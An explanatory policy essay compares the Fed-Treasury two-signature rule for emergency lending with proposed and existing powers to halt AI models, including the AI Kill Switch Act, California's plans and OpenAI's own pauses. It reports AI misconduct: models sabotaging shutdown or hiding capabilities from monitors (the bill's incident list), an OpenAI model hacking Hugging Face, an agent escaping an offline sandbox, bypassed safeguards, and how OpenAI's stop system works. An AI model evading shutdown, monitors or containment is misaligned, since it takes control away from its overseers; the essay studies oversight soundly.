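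The facilities were due to expire at the end of the year, so the Treasury Secretary could end them by doing nothing, whoever was right about the CARES Act. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation thinks the Fed had a better case for keeping the money, because the deadline most likely did not apply to funds the Treasury had already invested. Powell did not make that argument. He told the Senate Banking Committee that the Fed would have left the facilities in place as backstops, but that the decision about the money was entirely the Secretary's.

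Facilities were hard to start because the Federal Reserve and the Treasury both had to agree. They were easy to stop because both also had to agree to keep lending, so either could end a facility alone.

The Secretary could end a facility by refusing to extend it past its expiry date, but he had no formal way to close it before then. The shorter the term, the more often the Fed has to ask for consent. Under its April terms, the Main Street program was to stop buying loans on 30 September, less than three months after it opened, unless both the Fed and the Treasury extended it. If it had been given the full year that the Board's rule allows, it would still have been open when Yellen took over the Treasury in January 2021.

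Congress then made the closure hard to reverse. Mnuchin had left about one dollar of Treasury money in the facilities for each dollar they had lent. Kelly explains that the $13 billion left in the corporate bond vehicle could have supported $130 billion of lending at the original ratio of ten to one, if a new Secretary had agreed. Brookings thought there was a strong legal argument that Yellen could also put back the money Mnuchin had withdrawn. The relief law Congress passed in late December ruled out both by barring the CARES Act facilities from lending after 31 December, with eight extra days for Main Street, and taking back most of the money.

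The law also limited future programs. The Treasury may not use the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back a facility that is "the same as" one the CARES Act funded, except the one for asset-backed securities. Toomey had wanted to go further and stop the Fed itself from opening any "similar" facility. Nobody has tested what "the same" means, and Kelly wonders whether a new acronym would make a facility different enough. The limit applies to Treasury money, so as Scott and the Committee describe it, the Board and a willing Secretary could still open another municipal facility without a Treasury stake.

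The closure was also a weak test of whether the facilities were still reassuring investors. Bloomberg reported that stock futures fell 0.5 percent early the next morning, and on 1 December Toomey said he had seen no disruption in any financial market. Investors may no longer have needed the backstop, as he believed, but the prospect of vaccines may also have reassured them. Ellen Zentner of Morgan Stanley suggested at the time that credit investors would not sell if they expected a new Secretary to restore the programs within weeks.

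### Who was responsible for the results?

Kelly and Scott agree that the Treasury had the upper hand in 2020 but disagree about whether that was a problem. Kelly argues that the Fed has a duty to act as lender of last resort, and that the Treasury's politics kept it from lending as generously as the law allowed. Scott also thinks Mnuchin was too cautious, and says Congress had authorized him to risk the whole $454 billion. But he thinks the choice should belong to the Secretary, who should answer for it to Congress. Brookings takes a similar view of the Secretary's role but rejects Mnuchin's legal argument for the closure. It sees no threat to the Fed's independence when a Secretary insists that emergency lending reflect political constraints, because Congress designed the rule for that purpose.

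Scott's principle is more persuasive for Main Street, where losses came out of money Congress had given the Treasury. Kelly's complaint is stronger for the municipal facility, where the loans were safer and politics seems to have mattered more than risk.

Scott's principle works only if people can tell what the Secretary decided, and they mostly could not for the terms of the 2020 facilities. The Fed announced that "the Board" had lowered a minimum or extended a repayment period, and added that the Secretary had approved the program. Anyone reading these announcements would conclude that the solvency certificate was the Fed's idea. Scott believes it was the Treasury's, but neither institution has published the drafts that would show whose idea it was.

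Responsibility for the closure was much clearer because the Fed objected in public. Mnuchin signed a public letter, the Fed stated its disagreement the same evening, and 12 days later senators questioned him by name about the decision. Some accused him of sabotaging the next administration and others thanked him for following the law, but all of them knew the decision was his. While the two sides were still bargaining over terms, both had reasons to keep their disagreements private. The Fed needed Mnuchin's next signature, and Kelly notes that having a Treasury Secretary between it and Congress was also convenient for the Fed.

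## Does the check still work if one president controls both keyholders?

A two-key rule is useful only if one keyholder can refuse when the other agrees. If both take orders from one person, the second signature adds a step but no independent judgment, though keyholders with no common boss can still make the same mistake. The President can fire the Treasury Secretary at will, and nothing in the law helps a Secretary resist an order. So whether the two can disagree depends mostly on how well the law protects the Fed from the President.

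### How hard is it to capture the Board?

The seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. A President who filled only the seats that opened on this schedule would appoint two governors in four years and four in eight, one short of the five votes a facility needs. In practice, Presidents fill more seats because governors often leave early. But governors may not do what the President who appointed them wants. Trump chose Powell as chair and later likened him to an enemy.

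The rule that a President may remove a governor only "for cause" matters even more than the long terms. A President who could fire governors at will would not have to wait for vacancies or change anyone's mind, because a Board with fewer than five members can act by unanimous vote. Suppose five governors hold office and one opposes a facility that the President wants. The proposal fails because four votes are not enough. If the President could fire the dissenter, the remaining four could approve it unanimously. With seven governors and three opponents, firing all three would have the same result.

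### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

No President tried to fire a governor in the Fed's first 111 years. On 20 August 2025 the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency posted a letter accusing Fed governor Lisa Cook, a Biden appointee whose term runs to 2038, of mortgage fraud. It alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Board, she had claimed two homes as her principal residence at the same time. Within half an hour Trump posted that she "must resign", and five days later he sent her a dismissal letter. Cook sued, and a federal court ordered that she stay in office during the case.

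In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, five of the nine Supreme Court justices refused to lift that order. The majority rejected the government's claims that courts cannot review a President's reasons and that almost any concern about a governor's character counts as cause. A President must give a governor some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post linking to a news article did not meet that standard. Courts may also keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. Otherwise a President could remove a governor on weak grounds and lose the case only years later, after the votes that mattered.

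Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, also worried about the effect on governors who are never fired. If any past misstep could serve as a pretext, he wrote, a governor would think of that when deciding "what to say and how to vote". This matters for emergency lending because, when only five governors are in office, frightening one of them is enough to change the outcome.

The Court's ruling did not decide whether Trump may fire Cook, and it noted that he was free to try again. The hearing can be brief and entirely in writing, so a careful White House could probably complete it quickly. On 7 August 2026 the White House sent Cook a letter saying that Trump was considering firing her over the mortgage allegations, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) adds that the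 White House demanded a response and describes the allegations as unproven. The letter looks like an attempt to provide the procedure that was missing the year before.

If that attempt goes ahead, Cook's main protection will be the meaning of "cause", which the Court left partly open. The Court set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The question is whether the accusation shows unfitness for the job or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Mortgage fraud is hard to judge by this standard because the alleged conduct came before Cook's appointment, which favors her, but it concerns honesty in borrowing, and she helps regulate banks.

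The Fed's legal position is stronger than the 5–4 vote suggests. Of the four dissenters, only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Constitution lets a President fire governors at will. The government had not disputed that Congress could protect them. Justices Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett objected, among other things, that the majority had said too much at an early stage of the case.

### Why the Fed is an exception

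On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled the other way in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which concerned the Federal Trade Commission. Axios' *Supreme Court rules Trump can fire independent agency heads* (2026) reports that the ruling overturned Humphrey's Executor, a nearly century-old precedent that had protected members of independent commissions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenters warned that Presidents could now fire the heads of many other agencies without cause, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

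The Court treated the Fed differently because of its history. Ballotpedia quotes Roberts in the trade commission case saying that not every office Congress creates necessarily has executive power, and that the Court had given the Fed as an example. In the Cook case he traced a tradition of independent central banking from the Bank of North America, which predates the Constitution, through the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816. He added in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

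This limits how far Congress could copy the Fed's arrangement for something else, such as an AI halt, because it can no longer assume that a commission with fixed terms would be independent of the President. It would need a keyholder outside the executive branch, or one whose history persuaded the courts to make another exception.

The history also fits emergency lending less well than it fits interest rates. Thomas cites a Philadelphia Fed publication saying that the First and Second Banks did not act as lenders of last resort for other banks. The majority answered his broader point by saying that a tradition need not stay fixed, and it counted the lack of a lender of last resort among the causes of the panics before 1913. The Court upheld the Fed with its existing structure and enforcement powers, so the ruling does not threaten the governors' present role under Section 13(3). But the Court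 relied on the principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy, and many who accept that principle, including Scott, would still leave risky rescues to politicians.

### Warsh, Bessent and a new accord

Kevin Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026. Trump appointed both him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Huxiu's *新版财政部-美联储协议* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese analyst, describes them as close friends who learned from the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, a longtime critic of the federal debt. Their friendship does not show that either controls the other. Mnuchin and Powell were also friends, which probably helped in March 2020, but they still disagreed publicly that November.

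A proposed "new accord" between the Fed and the Treasury could matter more than the friendship. The name refers to a 1951 agreement that ended the Fed's duty to keep government borrowing cheap. Since 1942, the Fed had bought as many bonds as it took to hold long-term interest rates at or below 2.5 percent. Huxiu's analyst thinks the new accord would borrow from that earlier period of cooperation. The Fed chair and the Treasury Secretary would jointly explain the goals for the Fed's balance sheet (the total of its loans and securities), with the aim of lowering long-term rates. The government has a clear motive, since its net interest costs passed $1 trillion in fiscal 2025.

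An accord of that kind could extend the Secretary's influence well beyond approving emergency lending. Emergency loans, asset purchases and discount window loans all add to the Fed's balance sheet. If the chair had agreed to a joint goal for its size, the Secretary would have grounds to object to lending that does not legally need Treasury approval. But the same analyst says Warsh wants the Fed to concentrate on monetary policy and hand debt management back to the Treasury. An agreement that did only this might leave the Fed more independent, as the 1951 accord did.

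In *The New Treasury-Fed Accord Takes Shape* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks says he thinks an informal accord already exists. He points to a speech on 28 August in which Warsh sounded tougher on inflation. A month earlier, Warsh had sounded relaxed about inflation, long-term rates had jumped, and the Treasury had announced an unusual program to buy back its own debt to contain the rise. Brooks reads the speech as a way of keeping government borrowing cheap.

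He acknowledges that his evidence fits another explanation just as well. A chair who thought inflation was falling too slowly would have given much the same speech, and investors took it that way, raising the odds of a September rate increase from 40 to 60 percent. International Business Times' *Bessent Wants to Bring Treasury Yields Down. Warsh Could Complicate the Plan* (2026), published four days before the speech, treated the Fed's cooperation as something Bessent might eventually need but did not yet have.

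### A Secretary who wanted more lending

Bessent's clearest public request to the Fed that summer was for a bigger lending facility. On 31 July 2026 the Treasury and Japan's finance ministry bought yen to support the currency. Two days later Bessent wrote on X that the Fed should raise the limit on its lending facility for Foreign and International Monetary Authorities (FIMA). Japan then announced plans to use the facility to pay for further purchases of yen.

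Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) explains that a foreign central bank that keeps US government bonds at the New York Fed can borrow up to $60 billion against them. The Fed set up this line in March 2020 to calm markets and made it permanent in 2021. Japan could instead sell some of its bonds to raise dollars, but large sales would probably push up the interest rates the US government pays. With a higher limit, Japan could get its dollars without selling, and the Fed would create the money.

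The post objects that this would hand short-term control of the Fed's balance sheet to a foreign government, "in the least visible way available". It quotes Alfred Broaddus, who ran the Richmond Fed in 1995 and told colleagues he was sure a package before them was formally legal but saw it as "a raid on our independence". The loans would be quite safe, since US government bonds back them, but the post objects to who decides on them and for what purpose.

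The 2010 rule does not apply to this request, because lending through FIMA falls outside Section 13(3) and does not need the Secretary's approval. Even if it did, requiring that approval would not stop a loan the Secretary wants. Congress expected the Treasury to restrain governors who lend too much, but in August 2026 the Treasury was asking the Fed to lend more.

The Fed's own procedure stood in Bessent's way. Raising the limit requires approval from a subcommittee made up of the Fed's chair, its vice chair and the president of the New York Fed. The full Federal Open Market Committee can reverse the decision, so a majority must at least go along with it. A President therefore needs far fewer allies to increase this kind of lending than to open a facility under Section 13(3), as long as the rest of the committee doesn't object.

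### Four combinations of keyholders

How well the signature guards against abuse by a President depends on which keyholders would refuse the President. The table below compares the present rule with the rule before 2010, when the Fed decided alone. A "loyal" keyholder does what the President wants, and an "independent" one is willing to refuse. "Favors" means a facility designed to help the President's friends, and "withholding" means denying one that the President's opponents need.

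| Fed | Secretary | Favors, Fed alone | Favors, two keys | Withholding, Fed alone | Withholding, two keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Loyal | Independent | Possible | Stopped | Possible | Possible |
| Independent | Loyal | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Possible |
| Loyal | Loyal | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

When the Treasury Secretary and the Fed's governors are both independent of the President, the President cannot use either to reward or punish anyone. The Secretary can still stop governors who want to take reckless risks with public money, and the governors can stop a Secretary who wants to help an industry. The drawback is that an honest disagreement between them also blocks lending. This arrangement relies on the Secretary's character, because a Secretary who refuses the President may be fired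 the next day.

The Secretary's signature does the most good when the Fed is loyal to the President and the Secretary is independent. If five governors vote for generous loans to oil producers because the President asked for them, the Secretary can decline to sign. But this protection lasts only until the President replaces the Secretary with someone more agreeable, and it covers only Section 13(3). The Fed could still lend through FIMA to a foreign government that the President favored. The Secretary also cannot make the Fed lend if the governors withhold help from the President's opponents.

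The law tends to produce an independent Fed and a loyal Secretary, because a President can replace a Secretary at once but a governor only for cause. The governors can then block loans meant as political favors, but the danger is that the President will use the Secretary to withhold loans. In a crisis that hit cities and states, a President could have the Secretary refuse a municipal lending facility, or let one expire, because the other party governed most of the borrowers. The Secretary would not have to give a reason or even an answer. Mnuchin's reluctance to finance local governments shows that a Secretary can restrict this kind of lending, though not that he meant to punish anyone.

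If the Treasury refused approval, the Fed could still buy short-term municipal debt, but this would only partly help a state facing a year of lost taxes, which would need longer loans. Before 2010 the Fed could have set up a lending facility without the Treasury's approval, provided it resisted informal pressure of the kind Paulson allegedly applied over Lehman.

A Secretary in this position could also demand something in exchange for signing. If Bessent had asked for the higher FIMA limit during a banking panic, with an emergency facility awaiting his approval, nothing in Section 13(3) would have stopped him from withholding that approval until the Fed agreed. The governors might well have given in, because depositors would have been leaving and the FIMA loans were safe. There is no evidence that any Secretary has made such a trade, but the public would be unlikely to hear of one.

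A President with two loyal keyholders can grant favors and withhold help. Only the statute's limits remain, and they are weakest against favors to a whole industry. A program for oil producers, for example, would easily count as broad-based. The statute protects opponents who are denied loans even less, because nobody has a right to one. Two signatures would also suggest to the public that two authorities had considered the matter separately.

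The signature changes the result in only two rows of the table. It stops favors when the Fed is loyal and the Secretary is not, and it allows withholding when the Secretary is loyal and the Fed is not. The second situation is much easier for a President to bring about. Trump could have replaced his Treasury Secretary in a day, but Cook was still a governor a year after he first tried to fire her. The signature therefore probably does more harm than good as a protection against a President, and most of the protection comes from the governors' job security. The signature is better suited to its original purpose of letting an elected administration stop the Fed from taking risks with public money. Even a loyal Secretary can do that if the President objects to the risk.

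### Is control by an elected president legitimate?

Some people would welcome one President controlling both keys. Thomas argues in his Supreme Court dissent that Fed governors exercise executive power, and that the Constitution requires executive officials to answer to the President, whom voters can hold responsible. In his view, the case for an independent Fed is a case "against the Constitution". In a panic, the Fed, the Treasury and the bank regulators also need to act together, and they can move faster if one person settles their disagreements. Those who think risky lending is a form of spending already want elected officials to decide on it.

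These arguments support giving the President's side one key, as Congress did in 2010, but not both. Officials coordinated well in March 2020 and over a single weekend in March 2023 with a Fed that was free to refuse, so fast cooperation does not require control. If a President also controls the governors, requiring five of them to agree no longer screens out bad loans. The majority quoted Alexander Hamilton's reason for keeping the First Bank out of government hands, which was that its directors could then resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". His reasoning applies especially to a power that exists only for emergencies.

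Giving a President both keys would also do little for accountability. The Fed would announce the loans in the Board's name, so a President could take credit for the popular ones and blame the Fed for the rest. Britain handles this better because its Treasury takes responsibility for any loan it directs the Bank of England to make. Congress could adopt a similar rule for risky loans and keep the governors independent. The opposing view is right that independence leaves one problem unsolved. If the governors wrongly refuse to lend in a panic, neither voters nor the President can remove them.

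## Who could order an AI halt today, and whose consent would they need?

The Treasury Secretary's veto over Fed lending has no close counterpart for AI halts. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary forced two commercial AI models offline with a single signature. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require the deciding official to consult two colleagues but let the official overrule them. California's governor has proposed a shutdown power without naming who would hold it. The companies that build the models can stop them faster than any government could, and need nobody's consent to stop or resume them.

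### A one-page letter in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic, an AI developer, not to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it find and exploit security flaws in software. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

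*The Captured Exception*, a critical essay by harmoniousdiscourse, describes the order as a single page signed by the Commerce Secretary, with no court, hearing or published rule behind it. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein similarly argues that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

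As written, the Secretary's order restricted only one group of users, but Anthropic went offline worldwide because it saw no other way to comply. Nobody in the government had to justify a worldwide halt.

### One official decides, two advise

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security an explicit power to order large developers to slow, suspend or shut down their AI models. It would also require those developers to keep the technical means to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, days after news that an OpenAI model had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

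Under the bill, the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, must make the finding "in consultation with" the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. This is a weaker check than the "prior approval" the Fed needs from the Treasury Secretary, because the Homeland Security Secretary could order a halt even if the Commerce Secretary objected.

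Requiring the other two officials to agree would protect against careless orders more than against a President, since the President can fire all three. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the shutdown power.

### What would count as an incident

The Secretary may act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

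- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

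Only the second kind requires any harm. An AI agent that switched off a safety restriction to finish a routine task could count as a loss of control, because the bill's examples include altering safety restrictions without authorization. The Secretary's response must be "proportionate" to the incident, so a minor incident should not justify a full shutdown, but the Secretary is the first to judge what is proportionate.

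The trigger is also narrow because the emergency power applies only once an incident has happened. Supporters describe a power to act on risk. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the bill would let the government step in when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only in a list of things the Secretary should consider when writing rules about companies' shutdown tools.

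The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it could fail to cover the incident that prompted it. OpenAI said its model attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of the model's hacking skills. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a break-in at another company happened outside one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion applies.

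The June case fits no better, because people had found a way to misuse Fable 5, which is different from a model pursuing a goal of its own. Yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill addresses the problems caused by both incidents. The bill might do so by requiring companies to have a working off switch, but the Secretary probably could not have ordered anyone to use it in either case.

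The bill covers models whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, at companies that sell access to them and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The orders it lists include stopping a model from producing output and cutting off users, but not stopping training. Rep. Ted Lieu has said it would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to an article on his office's website.

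### How long an order would last

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and tell users as soon as practicable. Preserving the weights would let the company switch the model back on later. The Secretary would then verify compliance and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

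The order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the silence as a refusal. The company can also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

A Fed emergency lending facility lapses if the Treasury Secretary says nothing, whereas an AI halt would continue indefinitely if the Homeland Security Secretary said nothing.

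The fine for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, which would quickly ruin a company near the bill's revenue threshold. But a company that earned more than about $7.3 billion a year from a model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The government could also sue to enforce the order.

The slowest step might come before the order, because companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Until then, officials might not know that there was anything to halt.

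The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page.

### The Senate's draft and California's plan

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating a separate bill. The draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, an account of Reuters' reporting from September. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government would hold and who should run the safety tests. The choice of tester matters as much as who approves a block, because the tester would supply the evidence for it.

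A power to block releases works earlier than the power in Lieu's bill. It would stop a model before customers depended on it, so a mistaken order would do less harm. It would do nothing about a model that became dangerous after release or escaped from the company's own computers before release.

California's proposal goes further than either. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop verified plans for shutting down their models and accept independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024 (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*) but returned to the idea in September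 after a series of incidents with AI agents.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) does not define an emergency or name the official who would declare one. It also does not specify whose agreement that official would need, how long a shutdown could last or how a company could appeal. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. The announcement does not propose giving the power to the Office of Emergency Services, though that office might be a natural candidate.

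Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Senate draft would override state AI laws, so Congress could block California's shutdown power before the state creates it, or cancel it soon after. Newsom wants Congress to treat the state's framework as a minimum.

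A proposed California ballot measure would share the decision differently, through a new commission of seven appointed members, according to the summary in the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay a company's plans to expand its AI's capabilities. This resembles the Fed's Board more than a two-key rule, because the several people who would have to agree would all belong to one body.

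None of the three emergency shutdown proposals from California and Congress had become law by 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk officers.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, already has a comparable power. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. The article does not require another authority's consent.

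It is poorly suited to an emergency, however. The Commission may first open a dialogue with the company, and the remedy covers only a model's availability on the European market. A company could comply while still running the model elsewhere or training its successor.

### The powers side by side

"Not specified" in the table means that the bill, announcement or report describing the power leaves the point open.

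| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Whose consent | How long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export order (used June 2026) | Commerce Secretary | No published test | None apparent from the letter | Until lifted; under three weeks in 2026 | No hearing or court beforehand |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Nobody's; must consult two officials | No limit | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
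| Senate draft (September 2026) | Federal government, office not specified | Government judges a model unsafe before release | Not specified | Not specified | Federal court |
| California recommendations | The state, office not specified | "An emergency" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Proposed California ballot measure | Commission of seven | Imminent catastrophic harm | No outside body specified | Not specified | Not specified |
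| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Commission finds action necessary and appropriate | Nobody's | No limit | EU courts |
| OpenAI's own halts | OpenAI's staff or its monitoring software | Safety or security concern | Nobody's outside the company | Until OpenAI resumes; 11 days in autumn 2026 | A committee of OpenAI's board |

### Companies that stop themselves

Apart from the June order, the main AI halts of 2026 were companies' own decisions. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August. Its policy committed it to pausing once a model reached a "Critical" risk level, and OpenAI itself had judged that an unreleased model presented that level of cybersecurity risk (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused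 AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

The company's next pause, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to keep it offline. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, according to the Chinese newspaper article *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁"踩刹车"背后* (罗, 2026). But the planned automatic stop failed and staff were unsure whether to stop the job, so someone shut it down by hand only after two and a half hours.

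OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). No outside authority had to agree that those safeguards were in place.

In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a system that it says halts a model's output within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the steps in *OpenAI部署AI"控制室* (2026). Monitoring software sends the identity of a suspect job to the control system, which marks the job as stopped. Every job needs permission each time it requests more output from the model, so the stopped job's next request fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored permissions that have not yet expired. If the control system breaks or someone tampers with it, all requests fail until it recovers.

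This default reverses the one that failed in September, when the job kept running while people decided what to do. A fault in the control system now stops everything. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, but models already serving customers run on separate infrastructure with its own shutdown procedures.

OpenAI's introduction to the system does not specify who makes the "decision to intervene". In some cases no person has to, because the monitoring software can either raise an alarm or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

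OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) provides the closest thing to a second opinion inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The advisers can object to the leadership's decisions but can't block them, much as the Commerce Secretary could object to a halt under Lieu's bill but not block it.

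In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule, under which any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior, would need structured safety documentation to continue. Like a Fed facility, a run would then need a fresh justification to keep going, but OpenAI would presumably be judging its own documents.

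### Who should hold the switch?

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) discuss AI kill switches in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the law and national security website Lawfare. They object that lawmakers want these switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when using them is justified. They accept that public alarm is high, citing a poll in which six in ten American adults think AI destroying humanity is at least a moderate risk and half want development paused.

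The objection applies to some proposals more than others. California's announcement leaves all three questions largely open. Lieu's bill answers the first one clearly, since the Homeland Security Secretary decides, but its answers to the other two are weaker. It is unclear whether an order could reach models still in training, and the bill's list of incidents includes minor misbehavior but may miss the Hugging Face attack. Its answer to the first question may also be a bad one, since the bill does not explain why the Secretary should decide alone.

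The bill's sponsors and supporters made their case in July, three months before the article appeared, and mostly addressed whether a switch should exist. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to brakes, which let cars go faster, and expects customers to trust developers who have a switch. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters support requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that people want companies to have an off switch, but it doesn't show whom they would trust to order its use.

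Lieu comes closer to an answer when he says the government needs "clear authority and process". His office calls the Commerce Department's use of export law in June awkward. This argument is better than it may sound, because the government already has a power to halt AI models without the bill. The Commerce Secretary used it in June, by letter and under no published standard. The bill is a clear improvement on that letter because it includes a list of triggers, a right to petition, court review and a report to Congress.

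But the bill would not replace the export power. Its text does not limit what the Commerce Secretary can do under other laws, so a company could receive a shutdown order from Homeland Security and then an export order from Commerce. If California created its own halt power and Congress let it stand, a state official could order a halt too. This would be the reverse of a two-key rule, because any one of these officials could act alone, and a company that persuaded one of them to hold back would still have to persuade the others.

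## Would a second signature make AI halts safer?

Requiring a second signature would block some unwarranted AI halts, but also some warranted ones. Whether that is safer depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to halt a harmless system, how quickly the second official responds, and whether both officials report to the same person. In the worst emergencies, which could develop within hours, requiring both signatures before a halt is probably a mistake. The case for requiring the second signature soon after the halt is stronger.

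### Two kinds of error

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) study a similar choice for organizations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one decision-maker can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

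The same reasoning applies if the "project" is an AI halt. Suppose an alarm about an AI model reaches two officials, who judge it separately. If there is no emergency, each wrongly orders a halt with probability *a*. If there is one, each fails to order a halt with probability *m*. When both must sign, a wrongful halt takes two mistakes, so its probability is *a*². One mistake is enough to block a needed halt. Both officials order it with probability (1 − *m*)², so they miss the emergency with probability 2*m* − *m*².

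Nobody has measured these error rates for AI halts, so the table uses illustrative values of 5 percent for *a* and 10 percent for *m*.

| Who must agree | Wrongful halts when there is no emergency | Missed halts when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 5% | 10% |
| Both must sign | 0.25% | 19% |
| Either may halt alone | 9.75% | 1% |
| Both must sign, but they share one judgment half the time | 2.6% | 14.5% |
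| Any two of three must sign | 0.7% | 2.8% |

The fourth row matters because two officials rarely judge a case independently. They may read the same intelligence report, or the second may defer to the first. If this happens half the time, the second signature's benefits and harms are both halved.

In the last row, both errors are rarer than with one official. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) study how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given that more evaluations improve judgment but add cost. The calculation here suggests that missed halts increase more because everyone must agree than because extra people are involved.

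### When is a second signature worth it?

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is a real emergency. Let *W* be the loss from a wrongful halt, *M* the loss from failing to make a justified one, and *D* the loss from delaying a justified halt until the second official signs.

With one official, the expected cost of an alarm is (1 − *p*)*aW* + *pmM*. With two signatures it is (1 − *p*)*a*²*W* + *p*(2*m* − *m*²)*M* + *p*(1 − *m*)²*D*. Subtracting one from the other, two signatures are better if

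(1 − *p*)*a*(1 − *a*)*W* > *pm*(1 − *m*)*M* + *p*(1 − *m*)²*D*

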